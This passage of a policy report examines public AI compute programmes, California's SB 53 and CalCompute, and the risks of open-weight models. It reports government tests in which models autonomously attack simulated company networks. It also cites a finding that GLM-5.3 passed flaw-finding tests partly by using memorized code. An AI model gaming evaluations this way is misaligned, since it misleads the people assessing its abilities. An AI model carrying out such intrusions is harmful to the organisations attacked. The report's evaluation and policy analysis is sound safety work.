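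The grid could make oversight either easier or harder. If National Compute resells access to another company's chips, the owner may know only that National Compute is the customer. But National Compute would see how much each user rents across all its suppliers, which would expose a training run split among them. A know-your-customer rule should therefore apply to resellers as well as chip owners. Anjney Midha, one of the company's founders, says there should be thousands more companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which would leave regulators with far more developers to watch.

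### Eight years for one training run

Suppose NAIRR devoted all 5,000 chips to one model that needed 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in California's frontier AI law. At the speed assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40% of an H100's rating), the run takes

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about eight years. California Compute also gives the pilot's capacity as 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second). At 40% use, that figure implies ten and a half years. The difference arises because 3.77 exaFLOPS spread over 5,000 chips is only about 75% of the rated speed assumed above, which suggests that the campaigners had a slower version of the H100 in mind.

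The table shows the same calculation for the other programmes, and for a run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It assumes that every chip is an H100 on one fast network. India has a mix of chips, and neither India's nor NAIRR's chips are all in one place, so both programmes would take longer in practice.

| Capacity | 10²⁵ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, 5,000 chips | 58 days | 7.9 years |
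| India, 38,000 chips | 8 days | 1 year |
| One EU gigafactory, 100,000 chips | 3 days | 145 days |
| National Compute, 600,000 chips | 12 hours | 24 days |

NAIRR is therefore too small to rival the industry. Using all 5,000 of its chips for a year would cost about $131 million at $3 per chip-hour, less than the startup Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX every month. Split equally among 900 teams, the chips come to fewer than six each. This much compute is useful for graduate students and research on small models, but it's far too little to make private cloud companies lower their prices.

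The same figures should reassure people who fear that public compute will produce a public frontier model. To train one, NSF would have to turn away every other user for eight years, and the finished model would be badly out of date. The figures are less reassuring about models behind the frontier. If algorithms improve at the low estimate of a factor of three each year, then in two years the same 5,000 chips could match today's 5 × 10²⁶ model with about 11 months of training.

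A single gigafactory could complete the run in five months, so Europe could have a serious public competitor to American developers. Someone could also train a dangerous model there, so its operators would need the same reporting and security rules as private cloud providers.

### How much has gone to safety research?

The case for public compute on safety grounds depends on researchers using it for safety work. NAIRR's goals include AI interpretability, security and trust, but neither NSF nor the San Diego centre broke down its projects by subject when they announced the new phase, so outsiders can't tell how much of the computing went to safety researchers.

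The examples that programmes publicise mostly apply AI to other sciences. The 2025 announcement of NAIRR's operations centre highlighted results in agriculture, drug discovery, cybersecurity and education. Redtail's first users are working on climate modelling, air quality, drug design and aerospace engineering. Only the cybersecurity work is close to AI safety, and even that may concern ordinary software rather than AI systems. In India, Subbarao proposes giving researchers in safety and multilingual language processing a basic compute allocation with little paperwork.

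Federal priorities may push NAIRR further towards applied science. Ashley Atkins, the operations centre's deputy director, says the centre's work aligns with the Genesis Mission, which is about scientific discovery. A paper showing that a donor's chatbot can deceive its users may not count as a success for that mission in the way a better model of protein folding would.

Even a small share of public compute would be useful for safety research. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold a one-terabyte open model with some memory left for computation. If safety researchers got 5% of NAIRR's estimated capacity, or 250 chips, they could run 15 such models at once. That would be enough to examine the inner workings of large open models, but not to retrain them from scratch.

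To settle whether public compute helps safety research, NSF would only need to publish the chip-hours that went to each subject and the papers that resulted. The national portal should make this easier, because applicants will request computing from many suppliers through one system. Until then, the claim that public compute helps safety research rests mainly on argument rather than on a body of findings.

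In National Compute's Grid Defense programme, government agencies use an AI agent called Marshall to test models before deciding whether to use them. The agencies design their own tests and sensibly keep the details confidential, partly so that models can't learn to beat them. But developers can release a model whatever the results, and National Compute has a commercial reason not to upset AI laboratories because it gets some of its capacity from them.

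### What applicants have to show

Most public programmes screen applicants by who they are and how much compute they request. In India, the allocation depends on eligibility, the number of hours and the subsidy required. National Compute lets people with a .gov, .mil or .edu email address apply for access, and gives each public-sector user $100 in credits. An email address shows that someone belongs to an institution but reveals little about what they plan to do.

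Light screening is reasonable at this scale. A $100 credit buys 33 chip-hours, and a team with six chips would need more than 130 years to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. Asking every graduate student for a safety plan would waste a lot of time and discourage the small groups that public compute is supposed to help.

India's extra review of large requests is a good point at which to ask what a model could do, how its developers will test it and whether they will release the weights. A suitable threshold might be 1,000 chips for three months, since few academic projects come near that. Programmes should also check smaller requests that involve dangerous biology or hacking, because those risks depend less on the amount of computing.

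NAIRR's portal could make these checks more reliable than those of private clouds, which may be reluctant to compare customer records. The operations centre will coordinate many of the same providers, so it could total each team's allocations across them and notice when several modest ones add up to a large one.

### Would a ban on cloud credits end the donations?

Section 102 of the Vanderbilt model bill would ban cloud credits for startups, and NAIRR relies on very similar gifts. Microsoft offered the NAIRR pilot $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes how NSF pays the centre to support researchers who use Nvidia's DGX Cloud. The ban would not affect the federal supercomputers, but a court that read it literally could stop much of the other computing support that NAIRR provides.

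The ban's effect on the Genesis Mission pledges depends heavily on the definition of a cloud provider. Google, Amazon Web Services and Crusoe, which clearly sell cloud services, together pledged $250 million, about a tenth of the $2.4 billion total. Nvidia also has a cloud service, and if its entire $1 billion pledge is credits for that service, the ban could affect more than half of the total. Free access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models would probably be unaffected, because section 102 does not cover models.

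Companies could give money instead of computing credits, and NSF could spend it with any provider at the published price. But cash costs a donor more than credits for its own idle chips. If Microsoft has idle chips that cost $1 an hour to run and normally rent for $3, a $20 million credit costs it less than $7 million. Many donors would therefore give less under such a rule. The bill's ban on volume discounts would also stop NSF from using its size to negotiate a lower price, as India did when it invited bids.

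Congress could avoid most of this damage by exempting credits given to a public research programme. The programme, not the donor, should choose who receives the credits, and the donor should have no right to withdraw them because it dislikes the findings. The exemption would preserve some of the lock-in that the ban is meant to prevent, though Section 103's free transfers would reduce it, as would public ownership of more chips.

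## CalCompute and the joining of safety rules to public compute in California

California wants a public cloud, CalCompute, with its own hardware rather than borrowed hardware like NAIRR's. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, combined CalCompute with safety rules for frontier developers in two bills, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. Safety groups and an antimonopoly group campaigned for both, so the bills offer some evidence on whether the two camps can support the same policies.

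### SB 1047 and SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Wiener combined these rules with public compute because, according to the bill's opening findings, the state should avoid the most severe risks while making sure that academic researchers and startups, as well as large companies, can get computing power.

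Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The passages of his veto message quoted in the *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) don't mention CalCompute.

In March 2025, SB 53 contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections. By September it also imposed duties on developers, which drew on the advice of experts Newsom had convened after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

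| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those training models above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Main duty | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish safety policies and report serious incidents |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
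| Operators of large computing clusters | Must ask whether big customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
| CalCompute report due | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| CalCompute takes effect | After an appropriation in a budget act | After an appropriation in a budget act or another measure |

The official summaries of SB 1047 and SB 53 describe CalCompute's purpose in almost the same words. Wiener gave up much of SB 1047's safety regulation but kept nearly all of its public compute provisions, perhaps because they committed the state to so little.

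### What section 11546.8 requires

In the compute part of SB 53, which became section 11546.8 of the Government Code, the California Legislature set up a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design a cloud and left the decision to build it for later. The Secretary of Government Operations, a member of the governor's cabinet, appoints four members from universities and national laboratories and four technology experts. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three people from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The law reserves no seats for cloud companies or AI safety specialists, though either could be among the technology experts.

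CalCompute must include a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it and help its users, so a programme that only handed out vouchers for private clouds would not qualify. The law doesn't name the owner, but it requires the consortium to make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California (UC). The university could accept private donations for CalCompute, so a chip designer might still pay for part of it. Such a donor would have less power than NAIRR's donors, because the university would own the chips.

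The consortium's report must cover seven subjects:

- the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
- its governance and operation
- the "parameters for use", including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce, and fair ways to strengthen it
- any partnerships with companies or other outside bodies, with proof that they respect the ownership rule
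- ways to give priority to the existing public sector workforce

Two of the seven concern workers, and none is specifically about safety. The consortium dissolves once the legislature receives the report, so it would not supervise the cloud it designed.

### No sign of money, members or an official report

SB 53 appropriated no money, and section 11546.8 takes effect only when the legislature funds it. The governor's 2026–27 budget did request money for the law's safety rules, with one permanent post and $360,000 in one-time funding for the Department of Technology, which must review the law's definitions every year. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from 23 April, recommends approving that request. It also lists three items for the Government Operations Agency, none for CalCompute.

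Legislators could have added the money later in the budget process, but there is no evidence that they did. In May the UC CalCompute Coalition, a group of students, alumni and faculty that campaigns for the cloud, reported that the consortium had no members and could not have any without an appropriation. In August the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's list of required reports, still showed the January deadline and no filing.

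An official report by 1 January 2027 is therefore very unlikely. Even if the legislature had funded the work without announcing it and all 14 members took their seats in early December, they would have less than four weeks to estimate the cost of a supercomputer and decide who should run it. If the section has never taken effect, the deadline probably isn't binding.

California may also be reluctant to pay for the cloud itself. In the same budget agenda, the Legislative Analyst's Office advises rejecting a $4 million education programme, partly because the state expects deficits in later years. New York's Empire AI has a budget a hundred times the size of that programme's.

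A volunteer nonprofit that also calls itself CalCompute, and shares a website with the coalition, sought about $13,700 to write the framework report, with most of the money going to rent computing power. It described the report as due to the legislature and claimed a "mandate" for the work. The statute gives that task to the appointed consortium, so the volunteers' report would be a private submission. It could still save the consortium time, especially if it included a serious estimate of costs.

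### Dangerous uses of CalCompute

The law doesn't address misuse of CalCompute. The cloud is meant to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", but the law defines none of those words, and it does not forbid any kind of project or require anyone to report a large training run. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that CalCompute would "conduct research into the safe and secure deployment" of large models, but the statute calls only for research that benefits the public, which could include work unrelated to AI safety, such as crop science.

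SB 53's safety rules would not fill this gap, because most users of a public cloud would not reach their compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If CalCompute had 5,000 H100s, the estimated size of NAIRR, one project would need the whole cluster for 19 months to reach it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models developed by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too and need further legislation.

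SB 1047 would probably not have covered CalCompute either, although it imposed a duty on operators of computing clusters. The duty used the same cluster threshold as the revoked executive order, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. It also applied to a "person", which the bill defined with a list ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". This wording suggests that legislators did not have public operators in mind. A court might still have read the definition to include the University of California, because it lists corporations and the university is legally a corporation.

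The consortium could include safety conditions in the parameters for use that it recommends, since under the law these are "not limited to" a process for choosing users and projects. Sensible conditions to start with might be verified identities, a short description of each project, and the safety questions already suggested for India's largest requests.

Smaller projects involving dangerous biology or hacking would need a review too, since someone could fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁶ operations on 1,000 chips in less than a month. The review should not automatically exclude them, because researchers who study how to remove a dangerous ability from a model need models that have it. The operator could allow such projects if the weights stay on its own machines.

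Like a private cloud provider, the operator would also need the power to hold a suspended project's files, with a right of appeal to someone outside the university department involved. The consortium can only recommend these conditions, which the legislature or the university would have to adopt.

### Who sponsored the bills and what they got

Three interest groups sponsored SB 53, which in California usually means that they helped to draft the bill and campaigned for it. Two of them, Encode and the Secure AI Project, work mainly on AI safety. The third, Economic Security California Action, is an affiliate of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns against monopoly and for public investment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 13 other supporters in April 2025, including Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which both study AI safety. None of the 13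 is known mainly for antimonopoly work, so the alliance was a broad safety coalition with one antimonopoly partner.

The committee received no opposition, and an earlier committee had passed the bill 13–0. But members were considering the version without the new duties for developers, so neither fact is strong evidence of support for the final law.

There is no evidence that CalCompute won votes for the safety rules. Legislators never voted on the two separately. SB 1047 included CalCompute from the start, yet Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May 2024 to nine in August, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition. Newsom rejected one bill that included CalCompute and signed another a year later, so he presumably changed his mind because of the safety rules.

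The compute provision also failed to win over Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the best-known advocates of public compute. She had warned in March 2024 that the public sector was falling far behind industry in resources and talent, but she still opposed SB 1047, as did the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun and the members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Ro Khanna. According to the coalition, which favoured the bill, opponents feared that such a broad law could stifle open-source AI. Li later helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53.

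CalCompute may have helped to win the endorsement of the Economic Security Project, which already wanted public computing and supported both bills. The group was also interested in regulating developers. In its *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), its California director, Teri Olle, welcomed the guardrails on developers before she mentioned computing power.

The same press release claims much more for CalCompute than the law delivered. It describes a cloud that "provides AI infrastructure for startups, researchers, and entrepreneurs" and will reduce the market dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Olle called it "an investment in the computing power", although the law put no money into it. Safety groups and their antimonopoly partner both secured duties that the attorney general can enforce with civil penalties, but on public compute the law only set up a process for drafting a plan.

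The alliance has outlasted the bill. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *What Is CalCompute?* lists the Economic Security Project, Secure AI, Encode and the campaign group TechEquity as partners. If the safety groups are actively lobbying for the appropriation, they are helping with public compute, the half of the bargain that matters less to them. Being listed as a partner is weak evidence of such lobbying, and the appropriation itself would be better evidence.

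Safety and antimonopoly groups could easily both support SB 53 because neither had to give anything up. An unfunded public cloud adds no frontier developer to worry safety groups, and publishing safety policies does not protect large companies from competition. SB 1047 required slightly more compromise. The Economic Security Project supported that bill, which would have made large cloud providers question some of their customers. This is modest evidence that antimonopoly groups can accept screening, at least when it applies only to enormous training runs. Neither bill included structural separation or a neutrality duty, which would have been a harder test of the alliance.

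### The universities' own AI systems

While CalCompute waits for funding, California's public colleges and universities are planning AI systems of their own. CalMatters reported in November 2026 that the community colleges had asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network. UC is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, and California State University is in early talks with the other two systems.

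The colleges expect their network to cost a "fraction" of what commercial products do. UC's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would buy a year of ChatGPT for 175,000 people, so the colleges would have to serve more people than that to save money in the first year. This is plausible for the largest higher education system in the country, but it depends on how many students use the network and what it costs to run in later years.

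Administrators also want control over student data. Craig Hayward, who advises the colleges on AI, worries that data could leak from commercial providers even if a contract forbids them to train on it. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, which built an AI data centre after a $3 million donation, wants researchers to be able to finish an experiment without a company changing the model halfway through. Safety researchers have good reason to want such systems for the same purpose.

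The universities build these models by adapting open-weight ones, including Kimi and DeepSeek from China, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and don't plan to train any from scratch. They would still rely on the developers for better models, so they would gain more independence from cloud providers than from model developers.

The universities are still using commercial models. UC announced another agreement with OpenAI in the same month, and Cal State has contracts worth about $56 million that run through 2029. A UC spokesperson said OpenAI's models were more advanced than open-weight ones. UC San Diego, whose TritonGPT is the most developed of the universities' own systems, also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its head of AI strategy, Zachary Johnson, said open-weight models were adequate for the "vast majority" of users, though some computer scientists might need more.

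California's existing computing hardware could eventually form something like CalCompute. An 8,000-mile fibre network already connects the state's schools, libraries and universities, and about 20 community college districts and university campuses can use it to reach shared AI computing. The largest data centre on the network is at UC San Diego, whose supercomputer centre also runs NAIRR's new operations centre. The colleges want to connect every campus.

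This network would meet the law's preference for hardware within the university, but it would mainly serve students and staff, not the startups that CalCompute's supporters also want it to serve. At the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier for the Supermicro servers, $21 million would buy only 420 chips, which could run many chatbots but not train a frontier model. Approving the colleges' request would bring CalCompute into force only if the legislature specified that some of the money was for section 11546.8.

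## Do openly released and public models spread dangerous capabilities?

California's universities build their own AI systems on open-weight models such as Kimi and DeepSeek, which criminals can download just as easily. Some open-weight models can now attack simulated company networks without human help. A release adds more danger when it lets attackers do things they couldn't already do, and when defenders have had less time to prepare. Publicly built models raise the same concern in principle, although the existing ones are much weaker.

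### Why a developer can't take a release back

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. The US government could restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because Anthropic still controlled them. If Anthropic had published the weights, no order could have recalled the copies.

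Those copies would have spread quickly. The Llama model mentioned earlier had about 200,000 downloads a day. Many of these were probably repeat downloads, but a developer that discovered a dangerous ability one day after release would still have no way to reach everyone who had the model.

Developers also can't monitor how people use downloaded copies of a model. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, built systems to screen risky requests to its GLM-5.3 model and monitor the model's work, according to Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. People who run a downloaded copy don't send their requests to Z.ai, so the company can't screen those requests. Users can also remove the safeguards from a released model.

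Oversight of cloud providers would not fill this gap. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fits easily on a single server with eight H100s, which costs $24 an hour to rent at $3 per chip-hour. A provider looking for 30,000-chip training runs would have no reason to notice such a small rental. Weaker models don't need a data centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

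### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. If a criminal group breaks into 10 companies a year with existing software and would break into 14 with a new open-weight model, the marginal harm is four break-ins a year. But if the group could already break into 13 with an older open-weight model, the new model adds only one break-in.

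Comparing each model with the last one makes sense for a developer deciding on a single release, but it can mislead a government. If ten developers in turn release models that each let attackers break into one more company, each developer can truthfully claim to have made little difference, but the attackers end up breaking into 20 companies instead of 10. A government should therefore also compare today's models with those of a few years ago.

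Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same software flaws as Mythos without such models, which are often expensive and hard to access. This makes the marginal risk from skilled attackers look small, but we can infer little from it about people who lack their skill or time.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals would gain most from help with many tasks at once, because no single task holds most of them back. One person could direct a team of AI agents through a whole intrusion, on private machines where no developer would see it. NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, expects AI to increase the number and impact of intrusions up to 2027, mostly by improving existing methods. It also thinks capable open-source models probably lower the barriers for attackers. Both sources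 offer expert judgements rather than measurements of harm.

One danger comes from security fixes that software makers publish before users receive the update. An expert can study such a fix to work out how to attack people who don't have it yet. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had worked out attacks this way for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Experts could already do this, so the marginal risk comes mainly from the lower cost and the number of people who can now afford it. Software makers could reduce that risk by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

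### The case for openness

Openness, like public compute, helps safety research by letting outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. Researchers can also repeat each other's experiments on an identical copy of the model. AISI relies on open weights for some of its research.

Defenders can also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can respond.

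Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but his argument is less persuasive for defenders who have no access to the best closed models. Z.ai makes this point in its own favour. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed developers.

Open weights also make customers more independent of developers. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model privately, adapt it and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off from a downloaded model. Antimonopoly writers have good reason to value this independence, even if users still have to rent chips.

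### Four months or seven?

If open models trail closed ones by long enough, defenders can use the closed models to repair their systems before attackers get anything as good. Epoch AI estimates this lag by comparing open models' scores on its general capabilities index with the scores that closed models reached earlier. In May, it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

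For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty in each score is about ten points, so individual comparisons like this one are unreliable.

AISI measured cyber abilities separately in July. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

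Later tests of GLM-5.3 gave a similar range. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, put the model around four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry found a longer lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber skills.

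| What the testers measured | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, from January 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Simulated network attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber tests, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | The Straits Times |
| Combined cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Barry |

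These figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the lag grew or shrank during 2026. Only AISI's comparison with its own earlier results suggests that the lag shrank, and AISI warns that open models may not match the large jump closed models made in April.

The true lag could also be longer than the general index suggests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers may have trained on public test questions, or chosen their methods to do well on them. On the other hand, outside hosting companies may give testers a slightly degraded version of an open model, which makes it look worse than it is. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models because it did not try to get their best performance.

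A lag in months also doesn't show how much better the leading closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. If the best closed models can do something qualitatively new, a lag of four months may make a large difference.

### An open-weight model finishes the 32-step attack

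AISI's best-known simulated attack, The Last Ones, takes place on a company network of about 20 computers. A model has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 a few months later, it reached only step 11 on average.

Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, was the first open-weight model reported to finish all 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did so in one of ten attempts. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It appeared about three months after the first closed model to finish, sooner than any of the lags in the table would suggest.

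But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, the best of which finished in six or seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 also did much worse at writing code that exploits known flaws. The strongest models gained full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did.

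An unreliable model may be good enough for an attacker. At a 10% success rate, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full run with GLM-5.2 costs about $46, so ten runs with a similarly priced model would cost less than $500. In a real network, though, each failed attempt might alert somebody, while The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone gives it a way in and tells it to attack.

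GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released a month later, came closer to the closed models in some tests. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judge it similar to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without human help. The Straits Times gives the success rates as 12% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the case for restricted models.

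The security company Irregular found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a different assessment. In another test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had added to open-source programs. It used code memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Comparing a program with the memorized original makes an added flaw much easier to spot, so such tests may overstate how well a model finds unknown flaws. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may not affect the lag between open and closed models much.

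Two tests in November found an even smaller gap between open and closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws planted in newly written web applications, more than any of the five closed models. A Security, which ran the test, used each model in the company's own four-agent system, which may have helped the weaker models. In tests by the company Vals, DeepSeek completed 73% of tasks on simulated company networks, and Daybreak, an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for a GPT-6 model.

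The leading closed models have meanwhile become more capable. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a better-protected simulated network with no planted attack route. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats, including the lack of human defenders and a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

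OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match it between January and April 2027, which is a short time for a large organisation to replace old software. This estimate assumes that developers will still release the weights of models that capable.

### Biology in the laboratory

AISI's cyber results don't show how far open models have spread dangerous skills in biology. Most biology tests consist of questions rather than laboratory work. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models exceed its PhD-level baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60%. AISI also reports that they outperform such experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems. But a beginner who understands a correct answer may still contaminate a sample.

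In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work needed to handle a virus. The main measure was completion of the core sequence, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group achieved, a difference that chance could easily explain.

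The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin. A later analysis of the combined data estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a very large benefit for these beginners with these models, but a moderate one remains possible. Only about nine people completed the core sequence, which is too few to detect a small difference.

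Developers' own assessments cover newer models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings can hold because a trained team can use advice that a beginner can't follow.

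Neither source can show what an open-weight model released in 2027 would enable. The trial used older models and had no expert participants. Anthropic's finding is the company's judgement of its own closed model and doesn't include a comparable controlled trial. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models, including open-weight ones, and with some participants trained in biology would be more useful than another set of exam questions.

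### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that plans to publish weights needs protections that don't depend on its servers. The most promising one is to remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They filtered out texts related to biological threats, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data.

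To save computing, the filter first searched for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to check only the documents it had flagged. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The filtered models performed much worse on the removed subjects but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the removed knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That is more than ten times as much as earlier protections, which developers add after training, could withstand.

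Filtering has two limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool, so filtering works best for knowledge that is hard to find. Larger models also train on more text, which leaves more for the filter to miss. If 0.01% of a 15-trillion-token collection is dangerous and the filter catches 99% of it, the model would still train on 15 million tokens of dangerous text. That is a twentieth of the amount the small models resisted, but a much larger model may learn more from each page.

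Later research has both improved on filtering and found weaknesses in it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a model so that unwanted knowledge is confined to certain parameters, which the developer then deletes. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a common method of removing knowledge from finished models. Results are less encouraging for specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excluded many viruses from its training data, but Black and colleagues (2025) found that this protection was only partly durable.

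Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. Much dangerous biology depends on specialised facts that few other users need, but hacking mostly uses ordinary knowledge of programming and networks. Removing that knowledge would ruin the model for honest users, so for cyber abilities developers have to rely more on deciding when to release the weights and to whom.

### Apertus, EuroLLM and OLMo

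Publicly built models are usually open as well, though public ownership doesn't require it. The largest well-known example is Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. EuroLLM, which European universities and companies built with EU funding, covers all 24 official EU languages. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a private nonprofit that also receives public money. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to the institute's work on open models.

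The table compares these models with two commercial ones from 2024. The compute figures use the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The scores are averages over six tests of reasoning and language understanding. The Apertus team ran the tests on versions of all five models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (operations) | Average score | Licence |
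|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 67.5% | Apache 2.0 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 62.8% | Apache 2.0 |
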